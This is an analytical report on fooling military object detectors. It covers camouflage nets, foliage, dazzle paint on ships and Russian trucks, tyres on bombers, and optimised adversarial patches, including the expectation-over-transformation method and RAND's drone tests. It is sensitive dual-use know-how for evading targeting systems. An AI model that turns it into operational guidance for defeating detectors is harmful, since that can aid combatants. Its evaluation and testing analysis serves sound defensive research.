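Researchers sometimes use "threat model" in a narrow sense. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) defines it as a way to measure changes and the largest change permitted. NIST's broader categories of goal, capability and knowledge make it easier to compare the benchmark's attacker with a battalion trying to hide its tanks from a drone.

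| | Attacker in a norm-bounded benchmark | Battalion hiding tanks |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A wrong output for a given image | No strike on the tanks |
| Knowledge | Usually everything about the model | Little, unless it has captured a drone |
| Starting point | A test image picked at random | A position it partly chooses |
| What it can change | Every pixel slightly, after the camera has recorded the image | The tanks and their surroundings, by any amount, before the drone arrives |
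| Cost | Usually left out, or counted in computation and queries | Nets, labour and time |

Like the benchmarks, NIST describes adversarial examples as similar to an original sample, for instance by some measure of distance. An inflatable tank in an empty field has no original image to resemble, so it would not fit this description. Gilmer and colleagues prefer a broader definition that covers any input an attacker has designed to make a model fail, which would include the tank. In practice NIST applies its description loosely, since it also counts wigs and masks as evasion.

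To change every pixel after capture, an attacker has to break into the drone, its data link or the computers that process the video. Smith and Ingram (2025), of the US national laboratory Sandia, write in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* that once an intruder is inside, attacks on the software around a model are often more practical than mathematical ones. The intruder could alter the model's parameters, slow the model down or flood its users with false positives. Subtly changing the pixels is a specialised choice that might still appeal to an intruder who wants to stay hidden for months.

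The requirement that a perturbation be imperceptible is harder to justify. If an attacker changes a drone image of a tank too slightly for a person to notice, anyone who looks at the image will still see the tank. If nobody looks, the change didn't need to be invisible. Likewise, an analyst who checks a false alert created this way will see an empty field. Being inconspicuous helps mainly when someone might notice the tampering and warn others, and even then the altered scene only has to look ordinary, not identical to an earlier picture.

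### The case against the standard rules

Gilmer and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by looking for plausible attacks on real systems. They sorted attackers by how freely they can choose an input. The most restricted attacker must submit an input that a person cannot distinguish from the original. A second type must only preserve the original's content, a third must avoid suspicion, a fourth must include a certain kind of content, and the freest can submit anything. People who illegally stream a boxing match, for example, only need to preserve the content. They can crop the video or film a television screen, because their viewers will tolerate it as long as they can follow the fight. The researchers found plausible cases for every type except the most restricted, which most closely matches the benchmarks.

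*Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) studies printed attacks on election systems, where officials might notice visible marks. A panel of six election security experts judged which changes were imperceptible and settled on 16/255 for the max norm. Their judgement applies to print and is of little use for predicting whether an observer would notice changes to a vehicle in a field.

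A common motivating example in the research was a self-driving car misreading a subtly altered stop sign. Gilmer and colleagues replied that an attacker could knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Wind also knocks signs over, so a car has to cope with missing signs anyway. Similarly, an army can hide a tank from a recognition system by parking it in a barn.

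The researchers also tested what happens when an attacker ignores the budget. The best defence at the time for recognising handwritten digits had withstood many attacks limited to a max-norm budget of 0.3, or about 77 brightness steps. When they changed only background pixels, each digit stayed readable but the model's accuracy fell to zero. A second attack drew a straight line across the image at a random angle. It needed no knowledge of the model and typically found an error within six attempts. Handwritten digits are much simpler than drone video, so the numbers do not apply there, but the experiment shows that a model can pass the standard test and still fail against crude, visible changes.

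An even simpler attacker changes nothing and waits for the model to make an ordinary mistake. Many defences help this attacker because they make such mistakes more common.

The paper includes Goodfellow's disagreement with his co-authors on this point. He argued that the number of errors matters less to security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against several models. An error that appears every time is more useful to an enemy than a larger number of random ones. He also suggested weighing a defence's drawbacks against how often attackers will be present. In the CIFAR-10 figures above, the defended model is 5.9 points less accurate on ordinary images. If an undefended model got everything wrong under attack, the defence would raise overall accuracy once attacks made up more than about 7 per cent of inputs. That calculation assumes attackers use the kind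 of change the defence was trained on. Against an enemy who uses nets and barns, the defence might lower accuracy on ordinary images by 5.9 points without preventing any errors under attack.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

A later critique concerns the attacker's methods. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved computed adversarial examples. They also ran the study that NIST recounts, in which fraudsters had altered web pages by simple means. Their slides add that the vast majority of the pages that had left the detector uncertain were simply unlike anything in its training data. (The slides give the number of uncertain pages as 9,000, NIST as 4,600.)

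They also criticised how researchers measure the resources an attack requires. In a 2021 contest to evade a detector of fraudulent pages, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied on their knowledge of the subject. But the third-placed team was the first to submit and the winners were the last, so the query counts did not reflect the difference in human effort. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted people's work.

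Other papers have extended the argument. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews published "real-world" attacks and finds that some would not have achieved a real attacker's goals and that academics carried out others without malice. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about network intrusion detectors, whose operators do not let outsiders query them.

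There are several replies to the lack of evidence that real attackers compute gradients. One is that missing evidence proves little, since victims may never notice a successful attack. Apruzzese and colleagues end their slides by asking whether real attackers compute gradients, and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)". Another reply is that gradients are only a fast way to search. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker without them could try random changes and keep the best. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022) notes that computed attacks can run automatically and on a large scale, so they could take little effort after the initial work. Finally, NIST argues for white-box tests as a way to find the worst case, so its argument doesn't depend on what attackers usually do.

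The evidence also comes mainly from crime, where a fraudster who fails with one page can try another. An army has more money and more at stake, and it can recover crashed drones and study the models on board. It could then use the models' gradients to design paint or printed patterns, so white-box knowledge is a more realistic assumption in war than the fraud cases suggest. But the army still has to change something on the ground, because knowing the model doesn't let it edit the next drone's images in flight.

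This affects which defences are worth testing. Gilmer and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the best solutions to the norm-bounded problem did not seem to carry over to other kinds of attack. In a 2026 study with the US Army Research Laboratory, *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, Fang, Gong and colleagues observe that detectors generally resist tiny pixel changes better than classifiers do, which limits the practical effect of such attacks. They argue that detectors must also withstand plausible changes in a vehicle's appearance, such as paint, wear and decals. Norm-bounded attacks became the standard partly because testers don't have to check the labels by hand. When a vehicle is repainted or half-covered, someone has to record what was really there.

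## Camouflage: nets, foliage and disruptive paint

Camouflage can match a vehicle to its background, cover its shape, or make it hard to recognise in plain view. In Barton Whaley's scheme, the first two are forms of masking and the third is dazzling. Each method removes different cues, so a detector that works well against one may fail against another.

### What each method hides from a detector

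Matching the background weakens the edges that detectors depend on, the places where brightness or colour changes sharply. A green tank in front of a green hedge has only faint edges along its outline, so the network may score the whole area as background and detect nothing. But the tank's tracks and shadow may still give it away, and the match holds for only one kind of place, so the outline reappears if the tank drives onto a pale gravel road.

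Nets and cut branches hide parts such as the turret and wheels and make a straight-edged silhouette ragged. This can work even when their colours match the background poorly. A detector may still draw a box around a large object under a net, but with the barrel and tracks hidden, it has few features left to identify the object by. It may therefore mislabel the object rather than miss it.

Disruptive paint leaves the outline and all the parts in view, so a person can still recognise a striped truck. Bold stripes add strong edges that don't follow the vehicle's real structure, and they replace the colours the detector learned in training. They also tend to make the vehicle easier to notice, so they help only against an observer who has to recognise it before acting.

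### The TNO experiment

Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, measured the effect of real camouflage on a detector. Most of them work at TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied research. They trained the detector on 360 photographs of uncamouflaged vehicles, 24 for each of 15 military types, and tested it on 303 photographs of camouflaged vehicles from the web. They found camouflaged examples of only seven types, including the Leopard 2 tank and the PzH 2000 howitzer, so for comparison they used 190 photographs of those seven types without camouflage.

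The detector scored 86.6 mAP on the plain vehicles and 56.8 on the camouflaged ones. It scored lowest on foliage (54.1 on 93 photographs), followed by netting (60.4 on 141). It scored 75.4 on the other 69 photographs, which showed multi-spectral camouflage, a covering meant to hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor. Stein and colleagues attribute the difference to the cues that remain. Branches and nets break up the silhouette and hide edges, while multi-spectral camouflage mostly alters the surface and leaves the vehicle's contours intact.

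That explanation is plausible, but the comparison is uneven. The multi-spectral photographs leave out three of the seven vehicle types, both howitzers and the T-90 tank, and the other four may have been easier to tell apart. The plain and camouflaged photographs also show different vehicles in different places, so some of the overall fall may come from the scenes rather than the camouflage.

The detector lost almost 30 points mainly because it had trouble naming the vehicles, since six of the seven types have tracks, a hull, a turret and a barrel. Most of the photographs are close-ups from ground level, in which the vehicles generally remain clearly visible despite the camouflage. A drone with orders to attack any armoured vehicle would not need to distinguish a Leopard 2 from a PzH 2000, and might lose much less than 30 points. The experiment does not cover vehicles seen from a kilometre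 away, which fill only a small part of the image and which a net might hide altogether.

Stein and colleagues then tried to prepare the detector for camouflage without training it on any real examples. They used two image-editing models, Qwen Image Edit and Flux.2 Dev, to add foliage, nets or multi-spectral camouflage to the training photographs, with written instructions to leave the vehicle's structure and surroundings unchanged. For comparison, the researchers also drew black bars over 20 to 40 per cent of each photograph. The bars look nothing like camouflage, so they show how much a detector gains just from training on partly hidden vehicles.

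The table gives the mAP scores. In every row except the top one, a quarter of the training images were altered.

| Training images | Plain vehicles | All camouflage | Foliage | Netting | Multi-spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain only | 86.6 | 56.8 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| Plain and black bars | 87.5 | 62.6 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
| Plain and Flux edits | 87.3 | 61.4 | 59.1 | 70.4 | 66.5 |
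| Plain and Qwen edits | 87.7 | 69.9 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |
| Plain and edits by Qwen after extra training | 86.1 | 67.5 | 68.9 | 74.3 | 76.5 |

Qwen's edits recovered 13.1 of the 29.8 lost points without harming the detector's performance on plain vehicles. The black bars recovered 5.8, which suggests that a little under half of the benefit came from training on partly hidden vehicles. Realism mattered most for foliage, where Qwen's edits added 20.1 points and the bars only 4.5. When the researchers used the bars and Qwen's edits together, the overall score was 69.9, the same as with the edits alone.

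For multi-spectral camouflage, the score fell from 75.4 to 70.9 after the same training, although results varied by several points between runs. Neither editing model drew this camouflage convincingly, probably because general image collections contain few pictures of it. The researchers then gave Qwen extra training on real examples, 14 of them of multi-spectral camouflage, and the score rose to 76.5. It reached 79.8 when they raised the share of edited training images to half, but the overall score on camouflaged vehicles fell to 64.9.

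Training on too many artificial images generally made detectors worse. A detector trained only on Flux's edits scored 30.0 on camouflaged vehicles and 28.4 on plain ones. Stein and colleagues conclude that it had learned to recognise traces of the editing, which real photographs do not contain.

They tested only one detector, on a small and uneven set of images. They also concentrated on the one-quarter mix because it scored best on these same test images, so a fresh set might show a smaller gain. The more important restriction for a military reader is that the edits imitated the same three kinds of camouflage that the test contained, so the 69.9 applies to an army that has correctly guessed how its enemy will hide.

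### Dazzle paint at sea

Ships wore the most famous disruptive paint. In 1917 Britain began to cover them in bold geometric patterns, known as dazzle, to protect them from German submarines. Paint cannot reliably hide a ship at sea, because the light, the weather and the water keep changing. Norman Wilkinson, the artist who ran the naval camouflage unit, wanted instead to mislead submarine crews about a ship's course and size. (The zoologist Graham Kerr also claimed credit for the invention.)

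A ship's course mattered because torpedoes were slow. A German torpedo of the time travelled at 35 knots and took about 40 seconds to cover 750 metres. In that time, a ship making 22 knots would move more than 450 metres. The crew firing it had to aim at where the ship would be, and a wrong estimate of its course could make the torpedo miss.

About 4,000 merchant ships and 400 warships were painted in dazzle patterns, at a cost of £2.5 million, but there is no good evidence from the war that the paint worked. Lovell, Sharman and Meese (2024), in *Dazzle camouflage*, report that submarines sank, damaged or captured 3,725 Allied ships in 1917, compared with 1,523 the year before and 1,649 the year after. Submarine activity tripled in 1917, which probably explains the rise, and historians usually attribute the later fall to the convoys that the Allies introduced in mid-1917. The Americans often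 pointed out that only 1 per cent of their dazzle-painted ships had sunk, but they did not compare these with unpainted ones. The British found no clear evidence that the paint had ever confused the enemy.

In 1919 Leo Blodgett, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran the earliest known experiment to measure how much dazzle paint misled observers about a ship's heading. His observers looked through a periscope at painted model ships in front of artificial skies and turned a dial to show each ship's heading. The average error was around 60 degrees for some dazzle designs. Blodgett reported almost no error for ships in plain black or grey, which made dazzle look extremely effective.

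Meese and Strong (2025) reanalysed Blodgett's data in *Blodgett's (1919) “Ship camouflage” 105 years on*. They removed 40 of the 288 trials because of faulty arithmetic, a missing entry or errors above 90 degrees, many of which came from mistaking the bow for the stern. They separated two effects that Blodgett had combined. People tend to see a distant ship as sailing more nearly parallel to the horizon than it is, with or without dazzle paint. Dazzle patterns that imitate perspective also make the bow seem to point further away from the viewer.

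When a ship is heading partly towards the viewer, the horizon bias and the twist push the estimate in the same direction. When it is heading partly away, they work against each other. The average errors in Blodgett's data therefore give two equations:

horizon bias + twist = 31.4 degrees

horizon bias − twist = 18.0 degrees

The solution is a horizon bias of 24.7 degrees and a twist of 6.7 degrees, or 24.4 and 7.2 without one design that lacked the perspective effect. The twist, which is the part of the error Blodgett's patterns were meant to produce, was therefore about 7 degrees.

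This still did not explain why Blodgett's plain ships apparently lacked the horizon bias, which they should have shown. His thesis doesn't explain who judged them or how often. Meese and Strong therefore took photographs of his models, digitally replaced the patterns with grey, and showed both versions to 16 people. The horizon bias was 19.4 degrees in both, and the patterns changed the twist by only about 3 degrees. The grey ships were matched controls, ordinary objects of the same size and in the same place as the test objects, which show how much of an effect comes from the design under test. Without a reliable control, Blodgett could credit the paint with errors that people make about any ship.

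Lovell and colleagues tested dazzle on a computer model of the liner Mauretania. A regular pattern of circles in false perspective twisted the ship's apparent course by about 10 degrees, but its actual wartime pattern produced only about 1 degree more twist than plain grey. They also simulated torpedo attacks, in which dazzle gave little or no more protection overall than grey paint. The exception was large, fast ships facing experienced crews at longer distances, if the pattern produced a strong twist. The experiments measured systematic errors in judging course, but didn't test whether dazzle makes those judgments more erratic or the type of ship harder to identify.

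Identification is the part of the problem most like a detector's job. Lovell and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment in which Bekers, De Meyer and Strobbe tested a recognition algorithm, trained on unpainted ships, on two computer-modelled ships with dazzle patterns. Its accuracy fell from 72 to 56 per cent in bright weather, but the difference was smaller in poor weather. Dazzle may therefore disrupt software even when it hardly misleads a person about a ship's course.

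### Striped trucks in Ukraine

In late May 2026, photographs on social media showed Russian military trucks with vivid white markings over their usual dark green. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, identifies Ural and KAMAZ trucks with at least two patterns, including zebra-like stripes and swirling, leaf-like shapes. The paint even covered the wheels and tyres. The stripes look improvised, unlike the textures that researchers compute to defeat a particular model.

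Ukraine was then stepping up its drone attacks on supply traffic up to 200 kilometres behind the front. According to the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, the drones included the Hornet, which reportedly costs $6,000. Its operator selects an object, which software may already have flagged, and the drone then attacks it by itself. Neither RFE/RL nor Newdick quotes a Russian source on the purpose of the stripes, so the idea that they are aimed at AI is an inference from the pattern, the timing and the drones in use.

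Experts found the idea credible. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, told RFE/RL that patterns missing from a detector's training images would certainly affect its performance. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin said the paint pushes the trucks "out of distribution", which would make this a deliberate distribution shift.

Both men were reasoning from how detectors work, not from tests on striped trucks. *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), a news item from Humphreys's Radionavigation Laboratory, makes a stronger claim in its title and says that experts "confirm" the effect, but it repeats his remarks to RFE/RL and adds no measurements.

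A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian government initiative for developing military technology, told RFE/RL that Russian forces were "continuously testing new camouflage, and we are continuously adapting too", but declined to give specifics. They added that a human always authorises the strikes. The reply confirms that Ukraine pays attention to new camouflage, but not that the stripes saved any trucks.

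Neither report contains data on effectiveness, and Newdick says it remains to be seen whether the paint works. To measure its effect, someone would have to know how many striped and plain trucks the drones flew past on similar roads, and what share of each they attacked. Videos of strikes can't provide these figures because they don't show the trucks that the software ignored. Ukraine also has good reason to keep such figures secret.

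The experiments on other targets are only a rough guide to the effect of stripes on a truck. In the TNO study, camouflage that altered the surface had less effect than nets and branches. Stripes also leave the truck's shape unchanged, but they have much stronger contrast than multi-spectral camouflage. Dazzle reduced the ship-recognition algorithm's performance by 16 percentage points, but the ships were computer-generated.

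The paint's effect also depends on whether a person or software checks the video first. Humphreys said a person can easily see through the disguise. If a Hornet operator watches the road and picks a truck directly, the stripes may even help the operator by making the truck stand out. If the operator waits for the software to flag targets, a truck that the software misses may pass unseen. Newdick concludes that such paint is useful only where Ukrainians are unlikely to see the vehicle, even through a camera. The paint may also affect infrared sensors less than ordinary cameras.

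Newdick points out that the stripes could also become a disadvantage, because nothing else on the battlefield looks like them and Ukraine could train drones to hunt for them. Military and civilian vehicles share some of the roads under attack, and an ordinary green truck might be either, but a detector trained on the stripes would identify a striped truck as Russian and military.

### Tyres on bombers

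In 2023, Russia tried another cheap way of changing an object's appearance. Satellite images showed car or truck tyres laid across the wings and bodies of bombers at the Engels-2 air base, some 480 kilometres from Ukraine. Ukrainian drones had repeatedly attacked the base, and some observers thought the tyres were armour. The War Zone's *Russia Really Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Attack* suggested that they might break up the aircraft's heat signature and confuse missiles that identify targets using stored images, but said nobody knew how well this worked.

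The explanation gained support in September 2024 from Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. Moore said that many computer-vision models have difficulty identifying a plane with tyres on top of its wings, according to CSIS's event transcript, *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) presented the remark as confirmation of Russia's purpose.

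Moore's passage about the tyres was less specific. It described them as a "classic unclassified example" of how an enemy can upset a vision model, and did not mention Russia, its motives or any particular missile. The remark is good evidence that someone with access to military models regards the problem as real, but it doesn't show that the tyres at Engels-2 ever diverted a weapon. They may also have served more than one purpose.

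### Repainting and retraining

The tyres were part of a larger argument about how fast a military can update its software. When an enemy changes how its vehicles look, the military has to notice, collect and label new images, retrain the model, check that it still recognises the old vehicles, and get the new version to every drone or workstation that needs it. If this takes six months, Moore warned, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day and break the model again.

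At the same event, Gregory Allen of CSIS cited a colleague who studies the war in Ukraine and thinks models there need weekly updates because Russian tactics change every week. Allen said developers of self-driving cars have an easier task because stop signs stay red from week to week.

The speed of detector updates matters because camouflage can change. Suppose one side repaints all its trucks in a new pattern every 30 days and the other needs ten days to update its detectors. The detectors are then out of date a third of the time. If an update takes 40 days, they are always out of date, however well they score on earlier patterns.

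To change its camouflage, an army has to repaint every truck, while engineers can copy one retrained model to thousands of drones. If the engineers keep the old images in the training set, the army also cannot count on an earlier pattern working again. But Humphreys estimated that a model would need thousands of images of dazzle-painted vehicles, and soldiers can paint a new pattern by hand in an afternoon. Newdick leaves open how hard it would be for software to cope with an endless supply of patterns.

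After the first photograph of a striped truck, engineers might shorten the wait for training data by adding artificial stripes to the pictures they already have, instead of waiting for thousands of real ones. Stein and colleagues' results give some reason for optimism, because Qwen's edits improved recognition under foliage and nets without any real camouflaged vehicles in the training data. But in the multi-spectral results, a poor imitation did not help. Engineers would therefore have to check their artificial stripes against real striped trucks when they have hardly seen any.

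Developers could also train a detector to ignore paint and rely on shape. De Cubber objects that a military detector must not generalise too far. For example, an algorithm that has learned to recognise military buses should not also flag school buses. Similarly, a detector that accepts a truck in any colour or pattern may accept a grocer's truck. Resisting camouflage this way could therefore cause false positives on civilian vehicles, which a test of only military vehicles would not reveal.

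Moore favoured letting the people who use a model correct it by labelling new images and starting the retraining themselves, without an engineer beside them. Central Command planned to try five companies' tools with five groups of users in October 2024 and to grade the tools mainly on ease of use. Moore described users' ability to do this work as a hypothesis that might turn out to be wrong.

A detector's score on camouflaged vehicles therefore goes out of date. The TNO researchers did not change the camouflage again after their detector improved, as an enemy who noticed the improvement might. Running such a test once shows a buyer only how the detector handles the nets and paint in use that month. To learn how it will do in later months, testers would have to keep some patterns secret from the developers and record how far the score falls when these first appear. They could then give the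 developers images of the new patterns and count the days and labelled pictures needed to restore the score. Against an enemy who repaints every month, a detector that recovers in three days may be more useful than one that starts a few points higher but takes months to recover.

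## Patterns computed to defeat a model

Whoever painted the stripes on the Russian trucks probably judged the pattern by eye. An attacker who has a copy of the detector can instead use a program to search for the colours that most lower the detector's scores. This optimised pattern may be a patch printed on a sheet or a texture that covers a whole vehicle. It can change colours by any amount, unlike the norm-bounded changes in benchmarks, but only on surfaces the attacker can print on or paint.

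### One pattern for many views

The simplest method starts with one photograph of a truck and a patch of random colours on its roof. A program follows the gradient, as in a norm-bounded attack, and changes the colours step by step to lower the model's score for the truck. The finished patch may hide the truck from the model completely in that photograph but fail a second later, when the camera drone has moved a few metres.

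*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced the usual remedy, called expectation over transformation. The program optimises the pattern for a whole range of conditions at once. In simplified form, it looks for the pattern p that minimises

average of S(x, t(p)) + w · R(p)

Here x is a random photograph from a collection, and t is a random set of conditions, such as distance, angle and brightness. t(p) is the pattern as it would look under those conditions, and S is the detector's score for the vehicle with the pattern in place. R penalises patterns that are hard to print, and w is the weight of that penalty. Each step uses new photographs and conditions, so the program gradually moves towards patterns that work fairly well in most of them.

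Suppose one pattern cuts a truck's score from 0.9 to 0.1 when the drone is at 30 metres but has no effect at 60 metres, so the average score is 0.5. A second pattern cuts the score only to 0.4, but does so at both heights. The program selects the second pattern because its average is lower. If the detector discards boxes that score below 0.5, this pattern hides the truck at both heights.

This compromise can remove most of a pattern's effect. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) measured the reduction on 24 simulated aerial images, using a segmentation model, which labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes. Each vehicle carried a square pattern two metres wide. A pattern optimised for a single image made the model lose 47 per cent of the vehicle's pixels outside the square. A pattern optimised to work on every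 vehicle and from every viewpoint made it lose only 6.5 per cent of those pixels, and 3.0 per cent when the pattern also had to be printable. One image in which a pattern hides a vehicle is therefore weak evidence unless the same pattern also works in other images.

The attacker also has to guess which conditions to include when optimising a patch. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, optimised patches for car roofs with and without simulated fog, rain and snow. On ordinary test images, the patch optimised without weather lowered the detector's confidence by 73 per cent and the patch optimised with weather lowered it by 54 per cent. They conclude that simulated weather does not help. But the patch optimised with weather reduced mAP slightly more, to 4.1 rather than 6.0, so whether simulated weather helps depends on the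 measure.

### What printing, distance and angle take away

Ink cannot reproduce every colour that a screen can show. Shrestha and colleagues printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it and found the results about 46 per cent less vivid on average than requested. Restricting a pattern to colours that a particular printer can produce strengthened the attack against three of six segmentation models of one kind and weakened it against two of four detectors. Stricter limits weakened the attack much more. When the pattern also had to avoid fine detail and resemble an ordinary cargo marking, its success rate against one segmentation model fell from 4.2 to 0.1 per cent.

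A camera averages everything that falls within one pixel, so distance removes detail. If each pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, a decal two metres wide spans about 36 pixels. From twice the height, it spans 18 and fills a quarter as many pixels. Colours that alternate every few centimetres then blend into one dull shade. The truck shrinks as well, but a detector trained on distant vehicles may still recognise it from its outline alone.

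A flat pattern on a truck's roof looks half as long from 60 degrees off the vertical as it does from directly above, and someone standing beside the truck may not see it at all. Glare, dust and shadow also change its colours. The program can include all these effects in its range of conditions, but each addition forces a further compromise.

### From a printed turtle to whole vehicles

In 2017, the method's inventors demonstrated it on solid objects. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes their 3D-printed turtle, which a classifier mistook for a rifle from most angles. Other researchers introduced the adversarial patch, also in 2017, and by 2019 a printed patch could hide a person from a detector at ground level.

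A flat patch works only from angles where the camera can see it, so researchers moved on to textures that cover a whole vehicle. *R-PGA* (2026) describes how their methods changed. Early groups had no direct way to calculate how new paint would alter a computer-generated image of a car, so one trained a neural network to imitate the graphics software, and another used a genetic algorithm, which varies patterns at random and keeps the best. Later groups adopted differentiable rendering, which lets a program calculate how changing each spot of paint would change the image and, in turn, the detector's score.

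Most results for such textures come from simulation. Fang and colleagues point out that differentiable rendering needs the exact shape of the vehicle, the camera position and the lighting, which researchers typically know only in a simulator. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports a physical test on a 1:18 scale model covered in printed film. The texture succeeded in 66 to 73 per cent of cases, depending on the type of model attacked. The success rate was lower than in simulation, which the paper attributes mainly to differences between the simulated and real scenes.

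Fang and colleagues edited real photographs instead of using a simulator. Making the cars in aerial pictures look like the ground around them cut one detector's score from 98.3 to 18.3. A real car would need new paint every time it moved, so they also tried one theme for each type of scene, such as trees for car parks, and the score fell to 27.5. These figures combine the effect of blending into the scene with the effect of a pattern optimised against the detector. In a physical test, they projected edited images onto 3D-printed models, and the detector's confidence dropped clearly.

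Clothing poses a similar problem. *VFACamou* (2026) presents a method for generating patterns to wear, but still describes physical camouflage as "highly challenging" under drone reconnaissance because the viewpoint and light keep changing. Tests on full-size vehicles filmed from the air are rarer still, and the best known involved a Jeep in the Californian desert.

### RAND's experiments of 2022

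In 2022 Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, asked whether optimised patterns could hide a valuable object from US surveillance. Their report, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, also covers radar and combinations of sensors, but two parts of its work on cameras are relevant to patterns.

The first part tested how much an attacker needs to know. The researchers trained a small network that classified 73 per cent of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and then digitally changed every pixel of the test images. An attacker with full knowledge of the network cut its accuracy to 8 per cent. An attacker who knew only the design cut it to 15 per cent, and one who had only the training data cut it to 16 per cent. An attacker with neither, who had to build a substitute network, still cut it to 18 per cent. Blurring the substitute's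 training pictures, to imitate a different sensor, weakened the attack by only two percentage points.

Secrecy did little to protect this network. Zhang and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 pictures may be so uniform that any substitute ends up close to the original. Real surveillance images vary more. The attack also altered image files, so it is weak evidence of how well an army could fool an unknown detector with paint.

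For the second part, the team drove the Jeep around a desert property while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the technical details of what appears to be the same test. The researchers used four versions of a common detector and first pasted patches into image files. Two versions did so badly on unaltered pictures that comparing their results with and without patches means little. Of the other two, one was trained to find a military Humvee in drone pictures and the other to find cars in pictures from aircraft. The table shows their scores out of 100. Recall here is averaged over several overlap requirements and includes low-confidence boxes.

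| Patch | Humvee, mAP | Humvee, recall | Cars, mAP | Cars, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71 | 77 | 45 | 62 |
| Small, random colours | 71 | 76 | 40 | 56 |
| Small, optimised | 14 | 74 | 19 | 49 |
| Large, random colours | 71 | 76 | 27 | 38 |
| Large, optimised | 2 | 73 | 0 | 1 |

The large optimised patch cut the Humvee detector's mAP from 71 to 2 but hardly changed its recall. The detector still put a box around the Humvee and also reported many objects that were not there. Such a patch might overwhelm an analyst, but it would not hide the Humvee from one who checked every box. On the cars, the large patch did suppress real detections, cutting recall to 1.

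The team then printed patches on sheets four feet (1.2 metres) square and fixed them to the Jeep's roof or laid them along its route. According to Zhang and colleagues, the patches disturbed the detectors at low altitude. In their examples, the software reported the Jeep as two objects. The effect stopped above about 100 feet (30 metres), where the camera could no longer pick out the pattern clearly. Hartnett and colleagues, however, write that they could not find a single frame in which the patches worked as intended. The accounts may differ because the patches were not meant to make the software report two objects.

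Hartnett and colleagues suspect that the printed patches failed because of their scale. Their patch for satellite images was 160 pixels wide, and each pixel covered 30 centimetres of ground, so the patch would have been 48 metres across at its original scale. The printed sheet was about 40 times smaller. In a digital check, shrinking a patch to 89.5 per cent of its size was enough to cancel its effect. The printing probably did not cause the failure, since close-up phone pictures of the sheets still produced false detections. Digital copies of the patches also worked when the team pasted them into the desert footage.

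The Jeep test put the attacker at disadvantages that a better-prepared enemy could avoid. The team used expectation over transformation for only one patch, and varied only its size, between half and double. They report no improvement, but this range is much smaller than a factor of 40. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless concluded that an enemy would plausibly need patches the size of football fields, which moving vehicles could not use. This may be true for a camera hundreds of kilometres away, but it doesn't follow for a drone at 60 metres if the attacker designs the pattern for its printed size.

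### Would the patch fail every 3.3 seconds?

Zhang and colleagues also argue that even an almost perfect patch would not protect a moving vehicle. If a patch works in 99 per cent of frames and the drone records 30 frames per second, the detector finds the vehicle in 0.3 frames per second on average, or once every 3.3 seconds. They consider this enough for good software to track the vehicle. In an endnote, they add that the figure depends on errors in different frames being uncorrelated.

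That assumption is unrealistic for video. A truck travelling at 50 kilometres an hour moves less than half a metre between frames, and the light, angle and distance hardly change. The Jeep test is also evidence against it, because the patches' effect depended on altitude, and a drone usually stays near one altitude for many frames.

If a patch hides a truck in 99 per cent of frames, and each frame succeeds or fails independently, the truck's chance of staying hidden for ten seconds (300 frames) is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. If all 300 frames in each ten-second stretch succeed or fail together, the chance rises to 99 per cent. The patch still fails in 1 per cent of frames overall, but the truck is exposed for ten seconds about every 17 minutes, instead of for an instant every 3.3 seconds. Real footage lies somewhere between these extremes.

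Even if the frames were independent, the detections might be of little use. Tracking software can suppress brief false positives by ignoring any object that does not appear in several frames in a row. With a 1 per cent chance per frame, two detections in a row would occur about every five and a half minutes, and three in a row about every nine hours. Software without such a rule would catch the truck sooner, but it would also report every single-frame false positive. Testers therefore cannot tell from a per-frame success rate how long a vehicle stays hidden. They need continuous video and a record of how long each gap between detections lasts.

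### Why an attack rate needs a matched control

Even a plain sheet on a truck's roof may make a detector miss the truck, because the sheet covers hatches and edges that the detector may rely on and adds something that its training pictures may not contain. Suppose a detector finds 100 bare trucks, but misses six of them when each carries an optimised decal and four when each carries a plain sheet of the same size in the same place. The optimisation then accounts for only two of the six misses.

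The plain sheet is a matched control, like the grey ships in the dazzle experiments. Leaving it out could mislead both sides in a war. An army might go to great lengths to obtain an enemy's detector when a tarpaulin would have provided most of the concealment. A defender might buy software that recognises computed patterns and still be fooled by tarpaulins just as easily.

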